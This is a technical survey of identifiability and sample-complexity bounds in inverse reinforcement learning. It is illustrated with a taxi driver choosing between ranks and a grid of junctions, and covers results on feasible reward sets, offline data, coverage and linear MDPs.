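| Rank and choice | Probability | Reward if f is 16.09 at both ranks | Reward if f is 16.09 at the station and 17.63 at the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station, stay | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Station, move | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Airport, stay | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| Airport, move | 0.2 | 0 | 1.54 |

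The first reward gives the driver 1.39 immediately for choosing the airport. The second gives 1.54 for each hour that begins at the airport, so the benefit of choosing it comes an hour later and is discounted to 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39. Under both rewards, the driver is predicted to choose the airport 80% of the time at every rank and in every hour, so no number of recordings can distinguish them.

Still, the probabilities greatly narrow the set of compatible rewards. They rule out the zero reward, which would make the driver choose each rank half the time. They also replace the two inequalities given by a consistent driver with two equations, which reduces the feasible set from a four-dimensional region to a two-dimensional plane in the space of rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add that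 a noisy expert eventually visits every state it can reach, whereas an optimal one may never enter some of them. Recordings of an optimal expert then provide very little information about the rewards in those states.

This gain depends on knowing the form of the noise. The equations determine only the ratio of reward to temperature, so with λ = 2 every reward in the table would double. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the reward can be recovered up to shaping because of the entropy term in particular. Recovery can fail with other regularisers, such as those under which the expert never takes some actions, and for experts who must obey safety constraints.

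### Changing the discount factor or the environment

Demonstrations do not determine how much of an expert's preference comes from immediate reward and how much from future reward. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations from a second expert with the same reward can determine this if that expert has a different discount factor or acts in a sufficiently different environment.

Suppose a second taxi driver has the same reward and temperature but less patience, with γ = 0.5. If the reward is for choosing the airport, this driver also chooses it 80% of the time. If the reward is for being there, the delayed benefit is worth only 0.77, and the share falls to 68%. With about 60 of the second driver's decisions, the difference between 80% and 68% would be two standard errors. More decisions by the first driver would not help separate the two explanations, however many were observed.

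Changing the roads can also work, but some changes are much less informative than others. If roadworks make half of all attempted moves fail, a patient driver who is paid for being at the airport chooses it 78% of the time, and one who is paid for the choice does so 80% of the time. The analyst now needs about 1,500 decisions to tell the two apart. Cao and colleagues warn that two environments may identify the reward in principle but differ so little that small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward.

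Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement into a computable check. For each action a, the check places the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, where T¹_a and T²_a are the transition tables in the two environments, and then stacks the results for all actions. Two entropy-regularised experts identify the reward up to an added constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2S − 1. For the taxi drivers the rank has to be 3, and both the impatient driver and the roadworks give this rank. A second driver with the same patience on the same roads gives a rank of 2, however long the recordings are. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes failure in terms of shaping. Identification is impossible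 if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward, unless the change is trivial.

In tests by Rolland and colleagues, the condition held for all 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions. It also held for a grid of 100 states when the two experts differed only in how often their moves didn't go as intended, or only in their discount factors.

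A deadline has a similar effect to a change in patience, so a single environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward. In the last hour of a shift, a driver who is paid for being at the airport has no reason to go there and chooses at random, while a driver who is paid for choosing to go there still does so 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which recordings that end at a fixed time identify the reward up to a constant. The reward must not change over time, and the analyst must know what the expert receives at the end. Two-hour shifts are long enough to identify the taxi driver's reward in this way.

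For an optimal expert, whose choices contain no noise to learn from, Amin and Singh let the analyst design the environments. The first few offer the expert choices between pairs of states, which reveal the best and worst states. In the rest, the expert can either keep a state for certain or gamble between the best and the worst, and the analyst adjusts the odds by binary search until the expert is indifferent. The number of environments grows only as log(S/ε), so a problem with 100 states (S) and a permitted error (ε) of 0.01 takes about 20. However, few analysts could control the expert's environment this freely.

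Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic version, in which the analyst could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and penalty left an error of more than 5 on the worst square. The analyst had already seen the agent's action in every square, so more recordings from that maze could not have reduced the error.

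Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. Suppose the taxi driver earns more in wet weather wherever the taxi is. The driver cannot change the weather, so the bonus never affects a decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is unidentifiable, even up to a constant, whenever some part of the state evolves on its own. Lazzati and colleagues also point out that extra experts may be unavailable.

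### Restricting the reward

The analyst can also assume more about the reward. If it depends only on the rank, one expert is enough to determine it up to an additive constant. The 80% driver's reward must then be 1.54 higher at the airport than at the station.

Recordings can sometimes show that a restriction on the reward is false. Suppose an analyst assumes that the reward depends only on which rank the driver is at. The driver moves from the station to the airport 80% of the time but, once there, stays 90% of the time. The choices at the station imply that being at the airport is worth 1.54 more than being at the station, while the choices at the airport imply 2.44, so no reward based on the rank alone fits. But a false restriction can also fit perfectly. A driver who is rewarded for choosing the airport, not for being there, could choose it 80% of the time from both ranks, and the analyst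 would wrongly conclude that being there is worth 1.54 more.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features is a milder restriction. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, in which productivity changes on its own. Identifying the reward from two experts required a matrix of rank 799, but the actual rank was 552, so the reward could not be identified. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could identify the weights exactly from the same two experts.

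### Four meanings of reliable recovery

Reliable recovery means a small error with high probability, but the error can refer to four different things.

The error may be measured as the distance between the estimated and the true feasible reward sets. Recordings from one environment are enough to make this distance small if they cover the relevant states. If the analyst knows that the consistent taxi driver is optimal and never varies, one decision at each rank gives the whole set exactly. For the 80% driver, the estimated set becomes more accurate as the estimated probability does. But even with the complete set, the analyst still doesn't know which of the candidate rewards is the driver's.

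One can get a single answer by choosing a canonical reward from the compatible set and measuring the estimate's distance to it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it in the long run. For the 80% driver, this gives −1.16 for staying and −0.40 for moving at the station, and 0.29 for staying and −0.47 for moving at the airport. More recordings bring the estimate closer to these four numbers, but the numbers match neither reward in the table, even after adding a constant, so convergence to the canonical reward is not evidence that the driver has it.

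A third possibility is to measure the error in the parameters of a restricted class, after fixing whatever behaviour cannot reveal. In the rank-only class, the 80% driver's parameter is the difference of 1.54, and more recordings make the estimate of it more precise, but recordings of the consistent driver reveal only the sign of the difference.

Finally, the error may be the loss from using the learned reward in a new environment. The reward must then produce a policy within ε of the best one there, as judged by the true reward. The shaped reward of 0, 8, 0 and −10 from earlier produces an optimal policy while the road to the airport is open. If the road closes, a planner using this reward tries to leave the station every hour, because each attempt is worth 8. Under the true reward, each attempt wastes 1 in fuel, for a total loss of 10 compared with staying put.

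Shaping would have been harmless here if the bonus had depended on arriving rather than on setting off. But letting the reward depend on the next state creates another problem. While the road was open, no recording could show the driver setting off for the airport and ending up at the station, so the reward for that outcome could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, any choice of average rewards in the new environment is consistent with some reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly.

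Rolland and colleagues get more encouraging results by letting the reward depend only on the state and action. Their results hold when an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. In a 400-state grid where wind made the reward unidentifiable, four experts with different wind patterns were enough to plan correctly for any other pattern. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a guarantee covering every possible change in the transition probabilities requires knowing the true reward up to a constant.

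## How many samples recover the compatible rewards in small problems

Recordings from one environment can narrow down the expert's possible rewards but cannot identify which of them is the true one. Researchers best understand how much data this narrowing takes in problems small enough to list every state, such as the taxi driver's two ranks or the 100 junctions of the driver's town.

When an expert avoids an action, the analyst can infer what the expert dislikes only by knowing where that action leads. Demonstrations contain little information about this, and many of the best-known bounds count samples of the environment, not of the expert.

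### One reward with a margin

Ng and Russell's inequalities require exact transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples are enough when the analyst has to estimate these probabilities. They look for a single reward that depends only on the state and makes the expert's policy optimal, and they assume the analyst already knows that policy.

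For each state s and each action a that the expert does not take there, the inequality has the form F(s, a)·R ≥ 0, where F(s, a) is a list of S coefficients calculated from the transition probabilities. Leaving aside constant rewards, which fit any policy, there are three cases:

- No reward explains the policy. A taxi driver who changes ranks every hour is an example. Going to the airport implies that the airport is worth at least as much as the station, and leaving it implies the reverse.
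- Some rewards explain the policy, but under each of them another action is exactly as good as the expert's in at least one state.
- Some reward makes every departure from the policy strictly worse, as with the taxi driver who goes to the airport and stays there.

When every compatible reward involves a tie, no finite number of samples is enough, because even the smallest error in an estimated probability can break the tie in either direction. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume a margin, β. They rescale rewards so that the absolute values add up to 1, and assume that under at least one reward, any single departure from the policy lowers the average value of the next state by at least β. For the driver who stays at the airport, β can be as high as 1. If only one in a hundred attempts to change ranks succeeded, β would be at most 0.09, because the driver's choices would have little effect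 on where the taxi ends up.

Their method replaces the 0 on the right of every estimated inequality with a 1, which excludes constant rewards, and picks the solution whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Suppose every estimated coefficient is within u of its true value. Scaling up the reward that has margin β gives a solution whose absolute values add up to 1/(β − u), so the chosen reward's sum is no larger. The left-hand side of each true inequality is then at least 1 − u/(β − u), which is non-negative whenever u is at most β/2. The number of samples needed to make the coefficients this accurate is

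m ≥ 64/(αβ²) · [((S − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² · ln(4SA/δ)

The S² in this formula comes from projecting the estimated probabilities forward in time. In the proof, each further step can add up to S times the original error, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

Komanduru and Honorio summarise the bound as S² log(SA), which leaves out the margin and a term α, both of which can also depend on S. Here α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. These S probabilities add up to 1, so α is at most 1/S, and the bound grows at least as fast as S³ log(SA). On the road grid, α is zero because no junction leads directly to all the others, so the theorem applies only if the analyst can start sampling anywhere.

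An analyst rarely knows β in advance but can check the result afterwards. If the absolute values of the recovered reward add up to much less than 1/u, the expert's policy is optimal under that reward with high probability.

Komanduru and Honorio tested the method on 30 random problems with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each, at γ = 0.1 and a margin of about 0.0032. They sampled the transitions by choosing actions at random, so the experiments involved no demonstrations. The method found a correct reward in nearly every problem shortly after the number of samples they mark as sufficient, while Ng and Russell's linear programme did far worse. The marked number probably omits the constants in the bound. For five states, S² ln(SA)/β² is about 8 million, but the full formula gives about 700 million at δ = 0.05, even with α at its largest possible value. The tiny margin accounts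 for most of this size.

### A lower bound from Fano's inequality

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then asked how few samples any method could manage with. Their proof uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory about guessing games. Someone picks one of M problems at random, and a learner has to work out which one from the data. If the data carry on average an amount of information I about the choice, every method guesses wrong with probability at least

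1 − (I + ln 2)/ln M

Identifying one of M problems takes ln M nats of information, so a learner with much less will often be wrong, whatever method it uses.

The guessing game here has S problems, where S is also the number of states, and each problem has two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability. The other action's probabilities differ slightly from these, in a pattern specific to each problem. Each problem also has a reward that explains the expert's behavior in that problem and in no other, so finding a correct reward amounts to identifying the problem. One observed transition carries at most about 3.4/S units of information, and the learner needs on the order of ln S units, so the number of transitions has to grow as S log S. With 100 states, every method fails at least half the time if it has 47 transitions or fewer. With 200 states, the same is true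 for 114 transitions or fewer.

These are steps within one long trajectory. Metelli and colleagues describe the result as a bound on the number of trajectories, but in the proof the learner receives only one.

The upper and lower bounds are far apart. In the guessing game, the margin shrinks roughly as 1/S^1.5 and is only 0.0007 for 100 states. With that margin and α = 1/S, the upper bound from 2019 grows as S⁶ log S, while the lower bound grows as S log S. Komanduru and Honorio also give a version of the lower bound for smaller margins β, of order log S/(S²β²). The construction only works for margins up to about 1/S^1.5, so β must shrink as S grows, and this bound does not fall.

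They also ran five methods, including Syed and Schapire's MWAL, on problems with seven states and a margin of 0.0032. The lower bound for these problems is about 370 samples, while the full 2019 formula gives more than a billion. All five succeeded less than half the time with sample sizes near or below the lower bound, and improved only well above it. This is consistent with the bound but tests it only weakly, since a lower bound concerns the hardest problems and most methods do badly with very little data anyway.

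### Estimating the whole set

A single compatible reward may be very different from the expert's. In *Provably efficient learning of transferable rewards* (2021), Alberto Maria Metelli and three co-authors estimated the entire feasible reward set. They sampled every state and action equally often with a generative model, a simulator they could query at any state, and needed on the order of γ²SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples. But their guarantee only compares one reference reward from each set, true and estimated, with the other set. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues required every reward in each set to have a close counterpart in the other, which increases the number of samples needed by another factor of S.

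They consider tasks with H time steps and rewards between −1 and 1 that may vary with the state, the action and the time step. Every feasible reward then has the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − L_h(s, a) · [1 if the expert never takes a in s at step h, otherwise 0]

where V gives a value to each state at each step, L is a non-negative penalty, and the average is over next states s′. V and L can be anything that keeps the reward within its limits. The formula depends on the environment only through the average over next states, and on the expert only through which actions the expert ever takes. How often the expert takes them makes no difference, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions.

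The distance between two rewards is the largest difference between their values at any state, action and step. The Hausdorff distance between two sets of rewards is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

Whether small errors in the estimated transitions lead to small distances depends on which rewards the analyst allows. Suppose a driver at a fork turns east, which leads to a quiet street 51% of the time and a busy one 49% of the time, while going straight leads to each equally often. If the reward depends only on the street, the quiet street must be worth at least as much as the busy one. But if the analyst estimates that turning east leads to the quiet street 49% of the time, the busy street must be worth at least as much as the quiet one. The true set contains a reward of 1 for the quiet street and −1 for the busy one, but the nearest reward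 in the estimated set gives both zero. The distance is 1, and it would still be 1 if the estimate were 49.99%.

If the reward can also depend on the action, a bonus of 0.02 for turning east makes the original reward compatible with the wrong estimate, so the sets stay close. Metelli and colleagues use examples like this to show that small errors can have large effects when rewards depend only on the state, cannot change over time, or must satisfy a margin. Their bounds therefore apply to the unrestricted set, in which a reward for the driver's town consists of 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 numbers. Komanduru and Honorio can use state-only rewards because they seek just one reward and assume a margin, and their bound grows as the margin shrinks.

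### The bound and its factors

For this target, Metelli and colleagues proved that in the worst case every method needs on the order of

H³SA · (log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

calls to a generative model, each for a particular state, action and time step. They also analysed about the simplest method possible, called US-IRL, which makes one call for every combination of state, action and step, updates its estimates, and repeats until its error bounds are all below ε. It meets the guarantee with a number of calls of the same order, apart from logarithmic factors. In the worst case, then, a cleverer choice of where to sample has little to add, though it may help on easier problems.

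The proof uses two kinds of hard problem, one for each term in the bracket. In the first, every action in some state leads to a good or a bad dead end with equal probability, except for one unknown action that leads to the good one slightly more often. The expert does not take this action, and a compatible reward must be consistent with that choice, so the learner has to find the action among the A available. This search must succeed with probability 1 − δ, which gives the term log(1/δ). In the second, the expert's action leads to any of about S next states with equal probability, and each alternative action makes half of them slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with S, so by Fano's inequality the learner needs data proportional to S to identify the right pattern for each action.

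The remaining factors are simpler to explain. An error in a transition probability affects all the reward still to come, up to H steps' worth, so the learner has to estimate the probability to within about ε/H, which takes on the order of H²/ε² samples. The probability that is hard to estimate may be in any of S states and, if the transitions change over time, at any of H steps, which multiplies the number of samples by S and by H. If the transitions stay the same, the learner can pool samples from different steps, and H³ becomes H².

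Suppose the driver's town grows from 100 to 200 junctions, with δ = 0.05. SA doubles from 400 to 800. In the bracket, log(1/δ) is 3, so the sum rises from 103 to 203, and the bound grows by a factor of 3.9. The proof of the lower bound covers only δ up to 1/32, which is below 0.05, but the upper bound for US-IRL holds for any δ and grows by a factor of 3.8 with all its terms included.

Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra samples. With 100 states, reducing the failure probability δ from 0.03 to one in a million raises the lower bound by only about a quarter.

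The two bounds agree on growth rates, but their constants are very different. For the 100-junction town with fixed roads, 20 moves and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 680,000 calls at δ = 0.03, while the upper bound is about 150 billion at δ = 0.05. With an error of 0.1, planning for any reward in the true set by using the closest reward in the estimated set loses at most 2Hε = 4, a tenth of the range between the worst and best possible totals.

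A real road grid probably needs fewer calls than these figures. The S in the bracket comes from problems where an action can lead to any of about S states, but a driver who turns east either reaches the next junction or stays put. An analyst who knows this needs to estimate only one probability for each junction and direction, which should remove most of the factor of S. Doubling the number of junctions would then roughly double the number of calls.

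### Why calls do not convert into trips

Almost all of the 680,000 calls are for learning about the roads, so the driver does not have to make 34,000 trips of 20 moves each. In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues work out separately how many queries it takes to learn about the expert. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, one query per state is enough, so an analyst with an accurate map would need only 100 answers from the driver.

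An expert who varies takes more queries, since the learner has to see every action the expert ever takes. If each of these has a probability of at least π_min, the lower bound for a policy that does not change over time is

S · ln(1/δ) / (4 ln(1/(1 − π_min)))

For 100 junctions, π_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 710 queries. It does not depend on the permitted error ε, because the learner only needs to know whether the expert ever takes each action. The bound grows without limit as π_min approaches zero, because no fixed number of queries can rule out an arbitrarily rare action.

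Trips also collect data in the wrong places, since a recorded trip never shows what would have happened after a different turn.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

In practice, the analyst often has a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more data. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, gave what they describe as the first efficient method with a guarantee for this case. The data are K trajectories generated by a policy that may or may not be the expert's. For each state visited, the data also include the expert's action there, or at least whether the expert would ever take the recorded action. If the expert generated the trajectories, the recorded actions already provide these labels.

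The method estimates the transitions and the expert's actions by counting, and puts them into the formula with V and L. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward of each state and action, which is larger where there are fewer data. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism. It guards against chance overestimates, which could lead a planner to choose a road that appears only once in the data. With high probability, the penalized reward does not exceed the true one anywhere, for the same V and L. If it is also accurate along the expert's own trips, it leads to a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert.

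The guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient, C*, which compares the policy chosen to judge the estimated rewards with the policy that produced the data. For each state and action at each step, the ratio is how often the chosen policy visits that pair divided by how often the other policy does. If the chosen policy passes a junction on 20% of trips and the recorded driver passes it on 1%, the ratio is 20. C* is an upper bound on the sum of these ratios divided by SH. If the chosen policy uses a road that the recorded driver never takes, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

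When ε is small, on the order of H⁴S²C*/ε² trajectories suffice to recover the full feasible set. One factor of S arises because the guarantee covers every choice of V and L at once. An analyst interested in only a few candidates can replace that S with the logarithm of their number. Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order H²SC* · min(S, A)/ε². The two bounds differ only by a factor of H² if there are at least as many actions as states. The driver's town has 100 states and four actions, which adds a factor of 25 to the gap.

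Their result for recordings of the expert alone is one of the few stated in numbers of demonstrations. If one also judges the reward on the expert's own policy, C* is 1 and the number of trajectories is on the order of H³S²/ε². The formula, including its lower-order terms, gives tens of millions of trips for the driver's town and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total. Behavioural cloning needs roughly 20,000 trips for a similar loss in performance. Both figures omit constants, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that estimating the rewards wastes demonstrations if the analyst only wants to imitate the expert.

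### What partial coverage can reveal

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue that the usual definition of the feasible set is the wrong target for a fixed data set because it requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches, which the recordings don't cover. They instead require only that the expert earn the highest possible total reward from the normal starting point, so it no longer matters what the driver would do in the north-west corner.

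Even this set is impossible to learn from partial data, because it depends on where untried roads lead. Suppose a candidate reward gives the driver a large bonus for visiting the north-west corner, and no recording includes a left turn at the third junction. If that turn leads to the corner, the driver should have taken it, so the reward is incompatible with the recordings. If it leads to a dead end, the reward may be compatible. More recordings of the same kind would not show where the turn leads.

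Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets. The inner set contains the rewards that are compatible with the recordings wherever the untried roads lead, and the outer set contains those that are compatible for at least one possibility of where they lead. The true set lies between the two, and they prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from the data. The reward with the bonus for the corner is in the outer set but not the inner one. The inner set is never empty, because it always contains the reward that gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for everything else, although that reward adds little to what is already in the recordings.

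The first algorithm, IRLO, assumes a deterministic expert and has separate bounds for the two kinds of data. For trajectories from another policy, which show where actions lead, the bound is on the order of H³Z(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² trajectories, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for rarely visited states. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that this policy can reach, so it is at most SAH.

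The number of expert trajectories does not depend on ε at all. A single visit to a junction reveals what a deterministic expert does there, so the recordings only have to include every junction on the expert's routes at least once. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) goes through this kind of calculation. If the expert visits a given junction on at least a fraction p of trips, the chance that N trips all miss it is at most (1 − p)^N. For k junctions, the chance of missing any of them is at most k(1 − p)^N, and setting this equal to δ gives

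N = ln(k/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p))

If there are 30 junctions, the rarest is on 1% of trips, and δ = 0.05, about 640 trips suffice. If the rarest junction were on 0.5% of trips, that number would double. IRLO treats the same junction at different time steps as different states, so its p can be smaller.

A second algorithm, PIRLO, uses pessimism to produce one set that lies inside the true set and another that contains it, both with high probability. The expert is then exactly optimal under any reward from the inner set, even if there is too little data to estimate the sets accurately. PIRLO needs more samples than IRLO to provide this guarantee.

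Lazzati and colleagues also prove that data from a deterministic expert alone cannot close the gap between the inner and outer sets, however many trips the analyst adds, because the recordings never show where the other turns lead. Zhao and colleagues' result for expert recordings is consistent with this because it concerns only the accuracy of the estimated rewards along the expert's own routes.

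Imperfect demonstrators can help here because they take actions that an optimal demonstrator would not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers several demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the optimum, and keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits. One of its bounds on how much this set differs from an optimal demonstrator's feasible set depends on whether some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and actions about as often as the optimal one would.

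### Comparison of the bounds

The rates in the table omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Result | Target | Data access | Rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio, 2019 (upper bound) | One state-only reward that makes the expert optimal | Environment transitions; expert's policy given | S² log(SA)/(αβ²) | Margin β; every state reachable in one step with probability α |
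| Komanduru and Honorio, 2021 (lower bound) | The same | Transitions within one trajectory; expert's policy given | S log S | Margin shrinks as 1/S^1.5 |
| Metelli and co-authors, 2021 (upper bound) | Feasible set, compared through reference rewards | Calls to a generative model | γ²SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | Access to any state and action |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 (upper and lower bounds) | Whole feasible set | Calls to a generative model, nearly all to learn the environment | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² | Rewards free to vary with state, action and time |
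| Zhao and colleagues (upper bound) | Feasible rewards, judged on a chosen policy | Fixed trajectories with the expert's choices marked | H⁴S²C*/ε² | Finite coverage coefficient C* |
| Zhao and colleagues, expert recordings only (upper bound) | Feasible rewards, judged on the expert's policy | Expert trajectories | H³S²/ε² | Rewards between −1 and 1 |
| Lazzati and colleagues, IRLO, expert data (upper bound) | Inner and outer sets | Expert trajectories | log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − p)) | Deterministic expert; rarest state and step on the expert's routes has probability p |
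| Lazzati and colleagues, IRLO, environment data (upper bound) | Inner and outer sets | Trajectories from another policy | H³Z(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² | The other policy sometimes takes the expert's actions |

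## How the need for data grows with the number of states

Most of the bounds for small problems, such as a town of 100 junctions, grow at least in proportion to S, the number of states. In realistic tasks, S can be very large even when the map is not especially large.

### How states multiply

A state has to include everything that affects what can happen next or what the expert prefers to do. Suppose traffic in the driver's town depends on the time of day, and the driver sometimes turns off to buy fuel. The junction alone is then not enough, because the best turn at 3 a.m. with a full tank may differ from the best turn at 8 a.m. with an empty one. With 24 hours and 10 fuel levels, the 100 junctions become 100 × 24 × 10 = 24,000 states. The bound that Metelli and colleagues proved for the whole feasible set grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so the added detail multiplies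 the bound by about 56,000.

Continuous variables multiply the number of states in the same way. To use a method that lists every state, the analyst must divide each variable into bins, and m bins for each of n variables give mⁿ states. A car's position (two variables), speed and heading give 10,000 states with 10 bins per variable and 160,000 with 20. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has 14 variables, so 10 bins per variable give 100 trillion states. Wider bins reduce the count but merge situations in which the expert acts differently. If one bin covers the last 50 metres before a traffic light, a driver who always brakes at 20 metres will seem to brake at random.

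Many of these states may not matter, though. A driver who leaves at 8 a.m. every day with a full tank will visit only a small fraction of the 24,000.

### Seeing every relevant state

Suppose S now counts only the relevant states, and each of them appears in a trajectory with probability at least p. When p is small, the coverage calculation from the previous section, which gave the number of trips needed to see every junction on the expert's routes, is approximately

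N = ln(S/δ) / p

For S = 1,000, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.9, so about 9,900 trajectories are enough to see every relevant state.

In the formula, S matters mainly through p, which usually falls as S rises. Doubling S to 2,000 with the same p adds only 700 trajectories. But a trip of 20 moves passes at most 21 states, so the probabilities of visiting each state add up to at most 21. With 1,000 relevant states, the rarest therefore appears on at most 2.1% of trips, and with 24,000 on at most 0.09%. Even if the trips cover all states equally, the formula gives about 470 trips in the first case and 15,000 in the second, so the number grows slightly faster than S.

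Real trips visit states very unevenly, and most of the recordings are then needed to see the rarest states. Suppose 990 states each appear on 2% of trips and the other 10 each appear on 0.1%. About 490 trips are enough to see all of the common states with 95% confidence, but they will miss six of the rare ones on average. Seeing all 1,000 states with the same confidence takes about 5,300 trips.

Whether collecting data on rare states is worthwhile depends on the target. A learned policy that matches the driver everywhere except in a state that occurs on 0.1% of trips loses at most 0.1% of the largest possible total reward. But for an accurate estimate of the feasible set, a rare state can matter as much as a common one. A rare state can also matter for performance if a mistake there is extremely harmful, as when a child runs into the road.

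The length of the recordings also affects p. If the driver reaches some junction only after 12 moves, recordings that stop after 10 will never include it, so no number of them is enough. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* rules this out by assuming that trajectories have at least as many steps as there are states, since an expert who can reach a state can reach it within that many steps. This assumption is unnecessary for the driver's trips because they all end within 20 moves.

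Longer trajectories also take longer to record. If a driver circulates all day and has the same small chance of passing a given taxi rank on every move, doubling the trajectory length nearly doubles p and roughly halves N, so the total number of recorded moves stays about the same. Once the driver has parked, further recording adds moves without raising p.

### A linear environment does not remove the problem

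In ordinary reinforcement learning, the usual way to avoid visiting every state is to assume that a few features describe the environment. A linear Markov decision process has d known features φ₁, …, φ_d of each state and action, with

P(s′|s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′)

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

where the functions μ and the weights θ are unknown. A learner can find a good policy in such an environment with a number of samples that depends on d but not on S. One might expect the same of inverse reinforcement learning, but Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, proved that estimating the feasible reward set can still take on the order of S samples of the expert. This is true even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state.

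Lazzati and colleagues give the full proof in *Reward Compatibility*, using a very simple problem. In driving terms, each trip starts at one of S junctions, and the driver chooses once between the ring road and the centre. The only feature is 1 for the ring road and 0 for the centre, so the reward is one unknown number θ between −1 and 1.

One possible driver takes the ring road from every junction, which is optimal for any θ from 0 to 1. Each of S other possible drivers takes the centre from one particular junction and the ring road from all the rest. Their ring-road choices require θ to be at least 0 and their choice of the centre requires it to be at most 0, so the feasible set contains only θ = 0.

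Suppose a learner has asked about all but one junction, and the answer was the ring road every time. The driver may or may not make an exception at the last junction. The feasible sets for these two cases are a distance of 1 apart, so no estimate can be closer than 0.5 to both. A learner that is allowed to fail 5% of the time could skip a random 5% of the junctions, but the number of questions would still grow in proportion to S.

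Linearity does not remove the dependence on the number of states, S, because it restricts the transitions and rewards but not the expert's policy. Lazzati and colleagues show that a learner that already knows this policy can estimate the feasible set after exploring the environment for on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, which does not depend on S. When the policy is unknown, the lower bound also holds for experts whose suboptimality is within known limits, and for several broader families of environments.

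The example is somewhat artificial. A driver with a single exception is optimal only if θ is zero, so an analyst who was sure that the driver cared about the choice could rule out exceptions and would need to ask only one question. But the guarantee has to hold for every expert, including one who is indifferent between the roads.

### Scoring rewards by how well the expert does

The lower bound depends on treating compatibility as all or nothing. If a driver makes one exception among 1,000 junctions, θ = 1 is outside the feasible set, yet it explains 999 of the driver's 1,000 choices. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the feasible set with a score, which they call (non)compatibility:

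C(r) = max_π V_r(π) − V_r(π_E)

V_r(π) is the average total reward of policy π under the candidate reward r, and π_E is the expert's policy. The score is how far the expert falls short of the best possible average total under r. It is zero exactly when r is in the feasible set. If trips start equally often from each of the 1,000 junctions, θ = 1 scores only 0.001 for the driver with one exception.

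In the first section's example of two routes, the score depends on the toll weight. With weights of 1 on distance and traffic and 0.5 on tolls, the central route has a penalty of 22 and the driver's outer route has a penalty of 23, so the score is 1. Raising the toll weight to 0.9 reduces the score to 0.2, and the score is zero at any toll weight of 1 or more.

The task is now to decide, for any given reward, whether its score is below a chosen threshold. The CATY-IRL algorithm (short for "compatibility for IRL") does this in two phases. It first explores the environment without using a reward, collecting enough data to plan for any reward it is given later. Then, for each candidate reward, it averages the recorded trips' total reward, estimates the best possible total by planning with the exploration data, and compares the difference with the threshold.

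The demonstrations are needed only for the average, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of H steps. Allowing half the error ε and half the failure probability δ for this average, a list of M candidate rewards needs

N = (2H²/ε²) · ln(4M/δ)

expert trajectories. With 20 moves, a permitted error of 2 (a tenth of the largest total) and δ = 0.05, that is about 880 trips for one candidate and 2,260 for a thousand. The numbers are the same for 100 states and for 24,000.

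If the same demonstrations must work for every linear reward at once, the number needed is on the order of H³d·log(1/δ)/ε². The extra factor of Hd comes from the number of weights, since each of the H steps can have its own d weights. For unrestricted rewards, d becomes SA, so the number of demonstrations again grows with the number of states.

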